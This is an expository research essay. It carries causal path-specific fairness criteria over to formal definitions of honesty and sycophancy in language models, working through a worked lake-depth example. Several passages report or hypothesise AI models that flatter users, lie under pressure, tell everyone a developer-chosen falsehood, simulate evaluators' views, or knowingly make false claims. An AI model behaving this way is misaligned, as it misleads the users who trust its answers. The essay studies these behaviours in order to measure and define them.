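Labelling variables cannot separate a permitted path from a forbidden one when both pass through the same variable. In *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, Nabi and Shpitser (2017) consider hiring for construction work. They suggest that it is acceptable for gender to affect the decision through a strength test, but not through the number of children an applicant has. Suppose that having children also affects test results. Labelling the test as resolving would then permit the path from gender through children and the test to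 the decision, even if we find that path unacceptable. The lake example has the same structure if the tendency to please also shapes belief. Labelling belief as resolving would then permit that tendency's influence through belief, along with the influence of evidence. Kilbertus and colleagues acknowledge that a fuller treatment would require judging each path, but call this tedious in practice.

### Limiting the forbidden effect during training

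Nabi and Shpitser do judge each path. They define discrimination as the presence of an effect along disallowed paths, which makes the natural direct effect in the Carson test one special case. *A causal framework for discovering and removing direct and indirect discrimination* (2016) had made a similar proposal, with a threshold above which the effect counts as discrimination. Nabi and Shpitser build the limit into the fitting of a statistical model. They choose the parameters $\alpha$ that make the data $D$ most likely, subject to a bound on the estimated path-specific effect $g(D)$:

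$$\hat\alpha = \arg\max_\alpha \; \mathcal{L}(D; \alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \epsilon_l \le g(D) \le \epsilon_u.$$

The result describes what they call a "fair world", as close as possible to the real one but with little or no forbidden influence.

They tried this on records of criminal defendants from Broward County, Florida, predicting who would reoffend. For illustration, they permitted race to affect the prediction through prior convictions and forbade the direct path. In the unconstrained model, changing a defendant's race from white to black along the direct path multiplied the predicted odds of reoffending by 1.3. Keeping that factor between 0.95 and 1.05 reduced accuracy from 67.8% to 66.4%. Leaving race out of the model instead reduced accuracy to 64.0%.

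New cases are difficult because they come from the real world, not the fair one. If prejudice has lowered a new applicant's past ratings, those ratings still carry the forbidden influence. Nabi and Shpitser therefore average over the variables whose equations the constraint may have altered, and predict from the rest. They accept that this ignores information about the individual, but consider it unavoidable.

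### Correcting the variables downstream

Chiappa and Gillam argue that most of that loss is avoidable. Their criterion, path-specific counterfactual fairness, requires a decision about a person to be the same as it would have been if that person's protected attribute had been different along the unfair paths only. They meet it by correcting the affected variables for each person, without changing the model's parameters.

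Their linear example has a protected attribute $A$, two mediators $M$ and $L$, and a background variable, which we omit. To give it some content, suppose an employer scores job applicants. $A$ is 1 for women and 0 for men, $M$ is a rating from a former manager and $L$ is the amount of specialist training the applicant has completed. With invented figures, the equations are

$$M = 10 - 2A + \varepsilon_m, \qquad L = 5 - A + 0.5M + \varepsilon_l, \qquad \hat Y = -3A + 2M + 4L.$$

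The employer's score directly penalises women by 3 points, and former managers mark them down by 2. We forbid both influences. Women also choose slightly less training, and we permit that influence because we treat it as their own choice. But the managers' rating affects training too, so part of what we see in $L$ comes from the managers' bias.

Take a woman with a rating of 11 and 12 units of training. Her uncorrected score is $-3 + 22 + 48 = 67$. The correction starts, as in counterfactual fairness, by inferring her noise terms: $\varepsilon_m = 11 - 10 + 2 = 3$ and $\varepsilon_l = 12 - 5 + 1 - 5.5 = 2.5$. These describe how she differs from what the equations predict for a woman. We then recompute each variable, setting $A$ to 0 on the forbidden arrows and leaving it at 1 on the permitted one:

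- Her rating becomes $10 + 3 = 13$.
- Her training becomes $5 - 1 + 0.5 \times 13 + 2.5 = 13$.
- Her score becomes $2 \times 13 + 4 \times 13 = 78$.

The correction adds 11 points, which is the path-specific effect with its sign reversed. The effect is the direct penalty plus all the consequences of the lower rating: $-3 - 2 \times (2 + 4 \times 0.5) = -11$. In a linear model, subtracting this effect from the original score gives the same answer.

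Full counterfactual fairness would also have removed the permitted influence of sex on training, which accounts for the remaining 4 points, and given her 82. The correction leaves both noise terms unchanged, and together they put her 22 points above the average woman. If we removed the same 11 points but averaged over ratings and training, she would score 56, the same as every other woman.

Chiappa and Gillam make a similar complaint about Kilbertus and colleagues' method of cancelling a proxy. If the rating is the proxy, the employer could base the score on $4(L - 0.5M)$. This removes the managers' bias, but also everything the rating reveals about the applicant, including her $\varepsilon_m$ of 3.

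The correction depends on having the right equations. If the managers' bias is stronger than the model assumes, or takes a different form, the inferred $\varepsilon_m$ will include the difference, and the method will preserve it as though it were a fact about the applicant. To counter this, Chiappa and Gillam add hidden variables to the model and penalise any dependence between the inferred values of these variables and the protected attribute.

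They tested the method on census records, predicting whether a person earned more than $50,000 while forbidding the direct influence of sex and its influence through marital status. They report that Nabi and Shpitser's method reduced accuracy from 82% to 72%. Their own method reached about 79% accuracy after 15,000 training steps, compared with 83% without the correction. With further training under the penalty, its accuracy fell to 74%, no better than a dummy classifier's.

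### One definition with adjustable parts

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *PC-Fairness*, combine most of these requirements into one. Let $\pi$ be the set of forbidden paths, $\bar\pi$ all the other paths, and $o$ whatever we choose to know about the people concerned. The path-specific counterfactual effect of changing the attribute from $a_0$ to $a_1$ is

$$PCE_\pi(a_1, a_0 \mid o) = P(\hat y_{a_1 \mid \pi,\; a_0 \mid \bar\pi} \mid o) - P(\hat y_{a_0} \mid o).$$

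The first term is the probability of the decision when the new value acts along the forbidden paths and the old value acts everywhere else. The definition requires the effect to be zero, or no larger than a tolerance $\tau$. Different choices of $o$ and $\pi$ give the earlier definitions:

| Requirement | What we know about the person | Forbidden paths |
|---|---|---|
| No total effect | Nothing | All |
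| No direct discrimination | Nothing, or the protected attribute | The direct arrow |
| Counterfactual fairness | The protected attribute and all other features | All |
| No individual indirect discrimination | The protected attribute and all other features | Those through variables with no legal justification |

Wu and colleagues say that nobody had studied the last of these before.

### What the user of a definition must supply

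All of these definitions need a causal graph, and most of the methods also need equations. Data can contradict some graphs, but Kusner and colleagues stress that the assumptions behind counterfactuals are generally unfalsifiable, because even experiments on every variable would leave infinitely many sets of equations that fit the results. They recommend treating a causal model as provisional.

They also need a reference value, the state of the attribute that counts as no influence. At Berkeley the direct effect of sex is practically zero if we keep the women's choice of departments, but about 7 percentage points in women's favour if we keep the men's. When Chiappa and Gillam altered the Berkeley data to favour men and disadvantage women, neither sex could serve as the neutral case, so they averaged over both. For the lake question, we have used a prompt without an opinion as the reference.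 Using a prompt in which the user suggests A instead could give a different effect.

Someone has to decide which paths to permit, because the mathematics doesn't determine this. Nabi and Shpitser call the choice a "domain specific issue". For example, a fitness test may be a fair requirement for construction workers but not for accountants. In employment, the law partly settles the choice. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) connects the direct path to the legal doctrine of disparate treatment, which prohibits using the protected attribute itself. It connects indirect paths to disparate impact, under which an employer may defend a practice that disadvantages a group by showing that the business needs it. No comparable body of law governs how a user's opinion may affect a chatbot's answer.

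## Honesty as a condition on causal paths

The fairness definitions carry over to the lake question once we replace each of their parts with a counterpart:

| Fairness | The lake question |
|---|---|
| Protected attribute | The user's stated opinion, $S$ |
| Decision about a person | The model's answer, $Y$ |
| Variables that the attribute affects, such as choice of department | Belief, $M$, and the tendency to please, $T$ |
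| Permitted paths | Licensed influence, such as evidence |
| Forbidden paths | Forbidden influence, such as pressure |
| Reference value | A prompt with no opinion |

Fairness definitions permit some influences but never require them, so a university that admitted applicants by lottery would satisfy all of these definitions. A requirement for honest answers, by contrast, may need to specify both how much influence a remark should have and which paths that influence may take.

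The graph has four paths from the remark to the answer: repetition ($S \to Y$), evidence ($S \to M \to Y$), an answer changed to please ($S \to T \to Y$) and a belief changed to please ($S \to T \to M \to Y$). We can use it to test four possible requirements. As before, $M$ is the log-odds of B. Given the question alone, $M$ is $-1.5$, a probability of 18%.

### Total invariance

The simplest requirement is that the remark never changes the answer. In every run, with the noise held fixed,

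$$Y(1) = Y(0).$$

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, studied this idea for text classifiers. A program that judges whether a review is favourable should not change its verdict when "tasty Mexican food" becomes "tasty Indian food". Let $Z$ be the feature that should not matter and $X(z)$ the text as it would have been with $Z$ set to $z$. A predictor $f$ is counterfactually invariant to $Z$ if, with probability 1,

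$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'.$$

When $Z$ is a protected attribute, they note, this is equivalent to counterfactual fairness.

Often nobody can produce the second version of a text, so Veitch and colleagues also derived patterns that an invariant predictor must show in ordinary data. Under one causal structure, for example, its predictions must be independent of $Z$. That pattern can't be used for the lake question, because a confusing question can lead both the user and the model to B, and the theorem assumes there is no such common cause. But someone testing a chatbot can delete the remark and run the prompt again.

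Researchers have applied the same standard to sycophancy. *Position* (2026) argues for training language models to be self-consistent and treats sycophancy as a failure of invariance. In *THESIS-MoE*, Hassani, Abbas and colleagues (2026) measure a "belief push", the amount by which a user's stated belief raises the model's log-odds for the option the user favours, and set its target at zero.

A belief push of zero is the wrong target when the user is reliable. If this user is right about 90% of such questions, the remark multiplies the odds of B by 9, which adds 2.2 to the log-odds. The model's belief in B should rise from 18% to 67%, and its answer should change. An honest model would then have a belief push of 2.2 and count as sycophantic under the zero target. Total invariance to users' remarks also lowers accuracy. If a model is right 60% of the time on its own and its users are right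 80% of the time, an invariant model stays at 60% when it could reach 80% by weighing their remarks properly.

One could require invariance only where the feature is irrelevant. Veitch and colleagues let the analyst judge which associations are spurious. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender, and labelled each pair by whether the difference affects what a correct response requires. They trained for invariance only on the pairs where the difference has no such effect. A yes-or-no label works less well here, because a user's opinion on a factual question is nearly always relevant to some degree. The label would therefore exempt almost every question we want to test.

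### Influence only through belief

A more permissive rule lets the remark change the answer, but only by changing what the model believes:

$$Y(1, M(0)) = Y(0).$$

This condition requires the natural direct effect to be zero in every run. The pleasing model from the first section fails it because, if we hold the model's belief at $-1.5$ and add the remark, the remark's pull of 2 still changes the answer to B.

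But the rule treats belief as a resolving variable, so it clears the earlier self-persuading model, whose answer depends only on its belief, even though its tendency to please pulled that belief toward the user's view. With the remark, the model gave B a probability of 55%, whereas the evidence alone would have led it to only 27%.

The written reasoning of some models shows a similar process. *Trilemma* (2026) tested AI agents that had to balance honesty, confidentiality and finishing a task. In 20 cases an agent acknowledged in its reasoning that a claim was false and made the claim anyway. In 18 of them it argued the doubt away first, and in 12 of those it ended up treating the claim as true. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) traces a case in which a model reasons correctly until it mentions the user's circumstances. Within the sentence that mentions them, a measure of how strongly the model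 favours the correct answer falls from $+5.4$ to $-2.4$. Written reasoning is an imperfect guide to belief, and the agents in *Trilemma* were not responding to a user's opinion. But if their reasoning reflects what they believed, the agents in those 12 cases believed their claims by the time they made them, and a rule that permits all influence through belief would count them as honest.

### No influence through approval

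We could instead forbid both paths through the tendency to please and permit the rest. There are two ways to write this, and they give different verdicts. Starting from the prompt without the remark, we could switch on only the forbidden paths and require that nothing change:

$$Y(0,\, T(1),\, M(0, T(1))) = Y(0).$$

The self-persuading model passes, because the pull alone raises its belief only to $-0.3$ and it still answers A. Yet the pull did determine the answer it actually gave. We therefore need to start from the prompt with the remark and switch the forbidden paths off:

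$$Y(1) = Y(1,\, T(0),\, M(1, T(0))).$$

Now the left side is B and the right side is A, so the model fails. The versions disagree because the evidence and the pull change the answer only in combination. In Wu and colleagues' general definition, the second version corresponds to using the opinion the user actually gave as the starting value.

This rule permits gullibility. The credulous model, which adds 2 to the log-odds for any user, has no tendency to please and passes even when the user is guessing. A model that repeats the last letter it has read also passes. Gullibility may be common, since Shapira and colleagues found that models follow a user's false suggestion about as often when the user won't see the answer as when the user will.

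### Evidence with its proper weight

To exclude gullibility, we can forbid everything except the evidence path and also fix the size of the effect along that path:

$$Y(1) = Y(0,\, T(0),\, M(1, T(0))),$$

$$M(1, T(0)) - M(0) = \ln \frac{P(S = 1 \mid \text{B})}{P(S = 1 \mid \text{A})}.$$

In the first line, the model gives the answer it would have given if the remark had worked only as evidence. The second line is Bayes' rule in log-odds. It compares how likely the user would be to say "I think it's B" if B were deeper with how likely they would be to say it if A were deeper. We set the size of the remark's effect on the model's belief rather than on its answer, because the same remark can justify a switch in one case and not in another.

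For a user who always offers an opinion and is right a fraction $r$ of the time, whichever lake is deeper, the warranted shift is $\ln\frac{r}{1-r}$:

| How often the user is right | Warranted shift | Belief in B afterwards | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $-1.4$ | 5% | A |
| 50% | 0 | 18% | A |
| 62% | $+0.5$ | 27% | A |
| 90% | $+2.2$ | 67% | B |

The model is initially 82% confident in A, so it should switch to B when the user is right more than 82% of the time. If the user then repeats the remark more forcefully but gives no new reasons, the model's confidence should hardly change further, because someone who holds an opinion is likely to repeat it whether or not it is true.

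The warranted shift depends on how reliable users are on this kind of question. Suppose 90% of users say B when B is true, but the question is so misleading that 60% also say B when it is false. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, which warrants a shift of 0.4 in log-odds. A model that assumed users were right 90% of the time, as they are on ordinary questions, would shift more than five times as far as warranted.

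Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Resist and Update*, come closest to this requirement. They ask that a model's reports be invariant to forbidden influences, such as pressure and prestige, and responsive to licensed ones. In their benchmark, the model must infer which of two states holds from signals with stated reliability, so they can calculate the correct probability exactly. The same disagreement from a user counts as evidence or as pressure depending on the user's reliability stated in the prompt.

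They report these results for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model:

| What the prompt added | Share of answers that changed |
|---|---|
| A change of style or prestige only | 0% |
| Pressure with no information | 77% |
| Strong new evidence for the other answer | 98% |
| Disagreement from an expert | 60% |
| Disagreement from a user whose reports are random | 54% |

After the model received new evidence, its stated confidence was within about 0.02 of the correct probability. But it changed its answer almost as often for a random source as for an expert. An average over all users could look about right even if the weight the model gave each user was badly wrong.

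In ordinary conversation nobody states a user's reliability. Atwell and colleagues avoid needing an outside figure by asking the model for its own probabilities. They ask how likely a claim $X$ is, and how likely some evidence $E$ would be if the claim were true and if it were false. They then compute the belief the model ought to have:

$$P^*(X \mid E) = \frac{\hat P(E \mid X)\,\hat P(X)}{\hat P(E \mid X)\,\hat P(X) + \hat P(E \mid \neg X)\,(1 - \hat P(X))}.$$

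This test could be applied to a user's remark, but it was presented as a test of coherence. A model that assumes every user is right 88% of the time would pass, even though it would add 2 to the log-odds of a claim when the user is guessing. Bayes' rule gives the size of the update only after we decide how much to trust the user.

### A lie told to everyone

Even the requirement with Bayes' rule is not sufficient for honesty. Imagine that a developer trains a model to promote Lake Malawi. The model weighs remarks correctly, but adds 3 to the log-odds of B before it answers:

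$$Y = \text{B if } M + 3 > 0, \text{ otherwise A.}$$

For a user who is right 62% of the time, its belief in B rises from 18% to 27%, exactly as it should. It tells everyone B. The table compares it with the other models for the same user, including a stubborn model whose belief and answer never move:

| | Total invariance | Only through belief | Not through approval | Evidence at proper weight |
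|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasing | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Credulous | Fails | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Self-persuading | Fails | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Stubborn | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Promoter of Malawi | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

All four requirements compare the model's answers or beliefs under one condition with its own under another, so a lie that is the same in both conditions does not affect the comparison.

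*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a less contrived case, an "evaluation simulator" that gives whatever answer an evaluator would consider true, including when it believes otherwise. Friedl, Ward and colleagues prove that training on an evaluator's judgments can produce an evaluation simulator even if every judgment during training was correct. Such a model could tell every user the same falsehood without being influenced by any user's opinion.

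Friedl and colleagues also supply the missing condition. An answer is honest, they say, if it is the value that the agent itself considers most probable given what it has observed. For the lake question, this means that

$$Y = \text{B exactly when } M > 0.$$

The promoter of Malawi fails this condition because its answer is B although it assigns B a low probability. The condition also simplifies the path requirement. If the answer depends only on belief, the remark cannot influence it by being repeated or by prompting an answer meant to please. The path requirement then only has to ensure that the tendency to please does not affect the belief and that the evidence changes it by the right amount.

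Honesty in the narrow sense, agreement between assertion and belief, needs no condition on causal paths. I think such conditions are useful for a different problem, which Evans and colleagues called strategic delusion, in which a model keeps its statements and beliefs in agreement by believing whatever suits the user.

### Measuring statements against beliefs

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) test for lies by comparing a model's statements with its beliefs. They define lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief with the intent that someone accept it as true. For each of 1,500 propositions, a pressure prompt gives the model a reason to say something false, for instance in a press statement. They also ask about the same proposition three times in neutral terms, and add two indirect questions for yes-or-no propositions. If the neutral replies are consistent,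 they count as the model's belief. A statement made under pressure counts as a lie if it contradicts this belief, but an evasive reply does not.

None of 30 models current in early 2025 was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases. Ren and colleagues list lying rates for ten of them, ranging from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Models trained with more computing power had more factual knowledge but tended to lie more. To check the benchmark's labels, the researchers removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether its earlier reply had been true. Its answers agreed with the labels in 84% of cases.

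In the notation used here, MASK compares $Y(1)$, the answer under pressure, with $M(0)$, the belief held without pressure. This comparison works only if the prompt doesn't change the belief. A model that rightly switched to B because a user who is right 90% of the time said so would appear to be lying. Ren and colleagues therefore exclude prompts that might change beliefs, such as ones claiming that "new evidence suggests" something. This makes the benchmark a cleaner test of lying but removes the cases in which sycophancy is hardest to distinguish from learning.

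The promoter of Malawi would pass MASK too. It also answers B to neutral questions, so the benchmark would record B as its belief. To catch it, we would need evidence of belief other than its answers about depth. For example, we could ask it how much cable a survey ship should load for each lake. If it recommends more cable for Tanganyika, it is acting as though Tanganyika is deeper.

### Deception and intention

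Some researchers define deception in causal models of games, where one agent's choice affects another's. In *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, one agent deceives another about a claim if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other falsely believes the claim, and the first agent does not believe it.

Intention also has a causal definition. In *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024), an agent intends an outcome if it would be just as happy with another action that was guaranteed to bring the outcome about. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. He intends to get the money, because he would not start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. He does not intend to destroy the car, because he would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

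*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* combines these ideas in a war game. An agent is usually strong but occasionally weak, and its opponent attacks only if the agent retreats. The agent gets 2 points for avoiding attack, and a weak agent gets 1 point for retreating. A weak agent therefore defends, because defending scores 2 and retreating scores 1. If the opponent were certain not to attack, the weak agent would retreat and score 3. The weak agent deceives its opponent because it defends in order to prevent the attack, and the opponent wrongly believes it is strong.

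When the user's approval is the decision that the chatbot causes, the pleasing model deceives the user if it would have answered A had approval been guaranteed. The credulous and self-persuading models don't deceive the user, because they believe B. The promoter of Malawi deceives the user if it says B in order to sell holidays.

This definition covers the uniform lie that all four path requirements miss, but it excludes some dishonest statements. A model that believes B but agrees with a user who says A does not deceive the user, because A happens to be true. The promoter's false statements would not count as deception either if its bias were an accident of training that served no purpose.

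Attributing intentions to language models is also controversial. *AI Deception* (2025) instead defines deception by its effects. A signal is deceptive if it systematically produces false beliefs that lead the receiver to act in the signaller's favour. This is easier to test, but the paper concedes that it blurs the line between deception and hallucination, the confident production of false content. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) objects that such definitions are too coarse to explain behaviour, because a model can produce a misleading output without selecting it for being misleading. I would leave intention out of an honesty requirement, because it is hard enough to establish whether an answer matches a belief without also having to find the motive for a mismatch.

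### Sycophancy as a failure at a boundary

Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, place sycophancy at the boundary between getting on with the user and what they call epistemic integrity, which includes sticking to the evidence and correcting mistakes. They count a reply as sycophantic only if it meets three conditions:

- the user expresses a belief, preference or view of themselves;
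- the reply moves toward it;
- the move makes the reply worse in some way that matters for knowledge, such as its factual basis, its expressed uncertainty or its willingness to correct.

In one example, a user says that an adviser is overreacting and that a paper's introduction is already clear enough for a top conference. One reply mentions the introduction's strengths but suggests checking it against likely objections. The other says the adviser is probably too cautious and the introduction is ready. Both replies accommodate the user, but only the second omits a caveat it should have kept.

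This account covers praise, omissions and flawed premises, which are difficult to reduce to a choice between A and B. But an annotator who reads only one reply can't see what the model would have said otherwise. A model that tells every author their introduction is ready would appear to have moved toward this user, even though the user's remark didn't change its reply. The account doesn't apply to the promoter of Malawi when a user expresses no view, which is reasonable because a lie told to everyone is not sycophancy.

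Li and colleagues had three people annotate 48 items. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement was 0.67 for the final verdict and 0.72 for whether the reply had become worse. It was lowest, at 0.46, for whether the user had expressed a view at all. This is the value of $S$, which is given in the lake example. The sample is small, but the result suggests that real conversations may be hard to sort into prompts with and without an opinion, which has to be done before any paths are considered.

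### Hard cases

**Tone and tact.** Suppose the user adds that they have already printed "Malawi, the deeper lake" on 300 posters. A considerate reply would be gentler without being dishonest. We should divide the answer into content and tone, and apply the requirement only to content. Demir and colleagues count tone among the things that should stay the same when only a person's race or gender changes, but a user being upset is a good reason to change it.

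The division is not always clear, because a softer phrase can also express a different probability. "It's Tanganyika, but people often confuse the two" gives the user the same answer as a blunt correction, but "You may well be right" overstates the chance of B if the model assigns it a probability of 27%. A workable test is whether a sensible reader would have the same degree of belief after reading either version.

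The four requirements differ sharply on questions about the user. If someone asks which lake they would enjoy more and says they love quiet beaches, the remark should have a large effect on the answer. Total invariance would forbid the model from using it. Bayes' rule handles the case without an exception, because people report their own tastes reliably. A user who is right about their own tastes 98% of the time warrants a shift of 3.9 in log-odds, almost eight times the shift for the user who is right about lakes 62% of the time. The shift should be smaller if the user claims to love hiking but has turned down every hike the model has suggested.

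People can use the same words to ask about a taste or a fact. The statement "I love my poem" is conclusive evidence of the author's taste but weak evidence of what an editor will think.

**Selective emphasis.** A long answer can mislead even if every statement in it is true. Suppose a user is choosing between the lakes for a diving course and leans toward Malawi. The model has ten independent facts available, each of which doubles the odds of the lake it favours. Seven favour Tanganyika and three favour Malawi. Someone who started undecided and heard all ten would give Malawi odds of 1 to 16, or a 6% chance. If the model mentions only the three that favour Malawi and the user takes them for a fair sample, the odds become 8 to 1, or an 89% chance.

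Batista and Griffiths show that even a perfectly rational person will be misled if they assume that a chatbot's examples come from the true distribution when the chatbot has chosen them to fit the person's hypothesis. Every sentence in the answer matches what the chatbot believes, so comparing the sentences with its beliefs one at a time reveals no problem. Ren and colleagues deliberately leave omissions out of MASK.

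One remedy is to redefine $Y$ as the conclusion a sensible reader would draw from the whole answer. The promoter's trick of shifting everyone toward Malawi would then count as dishonest even if the model used only true statements. The new definition also explains why a one-sided answer is fine when the user asks for one. Someone who requests the best arguments for Malawi knows how the model chose them and will discount them accordingly.

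A user who says "I study lakes for a living, and I think it's B" gives both an opinion and a reason to trust it. If people with this expertise are right about 95% of these questions, the warranted shift is 2.9, and the model's belief in B should rise to 81%. The model would then be honest in answering B, even though B is wrong.

A user's confidence can be evidence, which raises the same difficulty. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) holds that a model yields to social pressure if it revises its answer because the user sounds certain, without any new content. But if certain users are right 80% of the time and hesitant ones 60%, the difference in tone alone justifies a shift of 1.0 in log-odds, and only the shift beyond that is due to pressure.

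A professional title in a prompt can give a model evidence of expertise and also influence it more than that evidence justifies. Yang and Yeung's method needs a version of the prompt that removes the forbidden influences and keeps the licensed ones, which they acknowledge is harder to write when one passage carries both. Deleting the title would remove the evidence of expertise along with the prestige. The four requirements are still well defined in this case because they refer to paths inside the model, but no edit to the sentence will show whether the model meets them. The formulas also don't determine how much deference a stated profession deserves, and someone has to decide that before calling any part of its influence forbidden.

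## When a path-specific effect can be identified

A requirement on causal paths can be precise even if nobody can find out whether a model meets it. A quantity is identifiable if the available data and the assumed causal graph leave only one possible value for it. We can prove that a quantity is not identifiable by finding two causal models that fit the same graph and produce the same data but give different values for the quantity.

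Whether an effect is identifiable therefore depends on the kind of data available. Someone studying sycophancy may have only a log of past conversations, or they may be able to run experiments with their own prompts. A developer may also have access to the model's activations, the numbers the network computes between reading a prompt and producing an answer.

### What logs and prompt experiments leave open

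A log may not be enough to identify even the total effect of the remark "I think it's B", because the question is a confounder. Randomising which prompts contain the remark solves this problem, but it doesn't show which path the effect took. Suppose a model writes down which lake it believes is deeper before it answers, and the answer always matches. Both are B in 10% of runs without the remark and 30% with it. The written belief may determine the answer, in which case the whole effect of 20 percentage points passes through it. Or an earlier computation may produce both, in which case the written belief doesn't influence the answer. Experiments that vary only the remark can't distinguish these possibilities, however many runs they include. Changing the written belief by hand would distinguish them, because the answer would change with it only in the first case.

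### Cross-world independence

Even an experimenter who can set both the remark and the belief can't fully justify the mediation formula from section two, which gave a natural direct effect of 0.32. *Clarifying causal mediation analysis* separates the independence conditions behind the formula into four. For the lake question, leaving out background variables, they are:

1. $S \perp M(0)$
2. $S \perp Y(1, m)$
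3. $M \perp Y(1, m)$ among runs with the remark
4. $M(0) \perp Y(1, m)$

The coin toss guarantees the first two. The third is that, when the remark is present, no hidden factor influences both belief and answer. Robins and colleagues describe a four-arm experiment that tests for such a factor by assigning both the remark and the belief at random. If the model answers B at different rates when it reaches a belief by itself and when the experimenter gives it the same belief, a hidden factor is present.

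The fourth condition is cross-world independence. No arm of the experiment can test it, because no arm contains both a subject's belief without the remark and the same subject's answer with the remark. Observing both would require running a subject without the remark, recording the belief, and then running the same subject with the remark and with the belief set to its recorded value. This is rarely possible with people.

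Robins and colleagues use an invented example to show that this condition can fail undetected in the four-arm experiment. In a region with river blindness, some people join a trial that randomly assigns them to take the drug ivermectin or not, and gives them access to a clinic that treats the drug's side effects. Everyone else chooses whether to take the drug and has no clinic. People differ in how willing they are to accept treatment. This willingness affects who takes the drug outside the trial, while inside the trial it affects who accepts the clinic's treatment and therefore how well they see. It does not affect both who takes the drug and their later outcomes in either group, so the experiment provides no evidence of a hidden factor. But the choice a person would make outside the trial is related to the eyesight they would have inside it, because both depend on willingness.

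Something similar could happen with the lake question. Suppose half of all runs begin with hasty reasoning. Without the remark, hasty runs end in belief in B 20% of the time and careful runs never do. With the remark, haste no longer affects belief, but a model that doesn't believe B still answers B in 70% of hasty runs and 10% of careful ones. These figures average to the 10% and 40% in the original example, so every experiment on the remark and the belief gives the same results as before. The average of $Y(1, M(0))$ is now

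$$0.5 \times (0.8 \times 0.70 + 0.2 \times 0.95) + 0.5 \times 0.10 = 0.425,$$

and the natural direct effect is $0.425 - 0.135 = 0.29$. The mediation formula would still give 0.32.

### Bounds without the assumption

If we drop cross-world independence but keep the other three conditions, the data still limit the natural direct effect to a range. For a binary mediator and a binary outcome, Robins and colleagues give these bounds:

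$$NDE \ge \sum_{m} \max\{0,\; P(M = m \mid S = 0) + P(Y = 1 \mid S = 1, M = m) - 1\} - P(Y = 1 \mid S = 0),$$

$$NDE \le \sum_{m} \min\{P(M = m \mid S = 0),\; P(Y = 1 \mid S = 1, M = m)\} - P(Y = 1 \mid S = 0).$$

The bounds come from how much two groups of runs can overlap. Without the remark, the model does not believe B in 90% of runs. With the remark and no belief in B, it would answer B in 40% of runs. The overlap is at most 40% of runs, if the first group contains all of the second, and at least $90 + 40 - 100 = 30$%. For runs in which the model would believe B without the remark, the same reasoning gives an overlap of between 5% and 10%.

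Adding these figures puts the average of $Y(1, M(0))$ between 0.35 and 0.50. Subtracting 0.135 leaves a natural direct effect between 0.215 and 0.365. The direct path's share of the total effect could be anything from 50% to 85%, compared with 74% under the assumption. More runs would not narrow this range, because the bounds are sharp: some causal model consistent with the data reaches each end.

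The range depends on how much the belief varies without the remark. If the model never believed B without the remark, both bounds on the average of $Y(1, M(0))$ would be 0.40, and we could calculate the effect exactly without assuming cross-world independence.

### The recanting witness

With more than one mediator, some effects remain unidentifiable even if all the noise terms are independent. Avin and colleagues give a criterion for finding them. They assume that the investigator can perform every possible experiment on the variables in the graph. A path is open if all its arrows carry the change in the cause, and blocked if at least one of them carries the baseline value instead. The effect is not identifiable if there is some variable $R$, other than the cause, for which

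- an open path leads from the cause to $R$;
- an open path leads from $R$ to the outcome;
- a blocked path also leads from $R$ to the outcome.

$R$ is called a recanting witness because the path-specific effect requires it to take its value under one treatment setting along the open path and its value under another along the blocked path. If there is no such variable and no hidden common cause, the effect is identifiable.

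The earlier question was how AZT would affect survival if antibiotics acted as though the patient had not taken it. This effect cannot be identified because pneumonia is a recanting witness. Its direct effect on survival requires its value with AZT, while its effect through antibiotics requires its value without AZT. AZT can also cause headaches, which patients treat with painkillers. The same question about painkillers can be answered because headaches affect survival only through painkillers, so only their value without AZT is needed.

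The proof for the antibiotics case relies on two models that no experiment can tell apart. We can adapt it to the lake question. Let $R$ be 1 if the model registers that the user favours B, which it may also do without the remark if the question's wording suggests it. There are three kinds of run, all equally common:

| Kind of run | First model: $R$ without → with the remark | Second model: $R$ without → with the remark |
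|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 → 0 | 1 → 1 |
| 2 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 1 |
| 3 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 0 |

In both models, $R$ is 1 in a third of runs without the remark and in two thirds with it. Suppose $R$ affects the answer along two routes, as evidence and as pressure, and either route alone is enough to make the model answer B. Both models then answer B in a third of runs without the remark and in two thirds with it.

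We find the effect of the remark as evidence alone by giving the evidence route the value $R$ has with the remark and the pressure route the value $R$ has without the remark. The first model then always answers B, so the effect is 67 percentage points. The second answers B only in the first two kinds of run, so the effect is 33 points. Experiments can show how often $R$ is 1 with and without the remark, but not how the two values are paired in a single run.

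Wu and colleagues developed a general method for calculating bounds in such cases. Because $R$ has two possible values, it can respond to the remark in only four ways: it is always 1, always 0, 1 only with the remark, or 1 only without it. The method finds the smallest and largest effects across all mixtures of these responses that fit the data. Here they are 33 and 67 points, so the two models in the table are the extremes. If we could rule out runs in which the remark makes the model less likely to register support for B, only the second model would remain.

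### Which honesty requirements survive

In the graph with the four paths, the tendency to please, $T$, affects the answer both directly and by distorting belief. If we ask for the effect along only one of these paths, $T$ is a recanting witness, because it must take its new value on that path and its old value on the other. The formula $Y(0, T(0), M(0, T(1)))$ was a problem earlier because it contains both $T(0)$ and $T(1)$.

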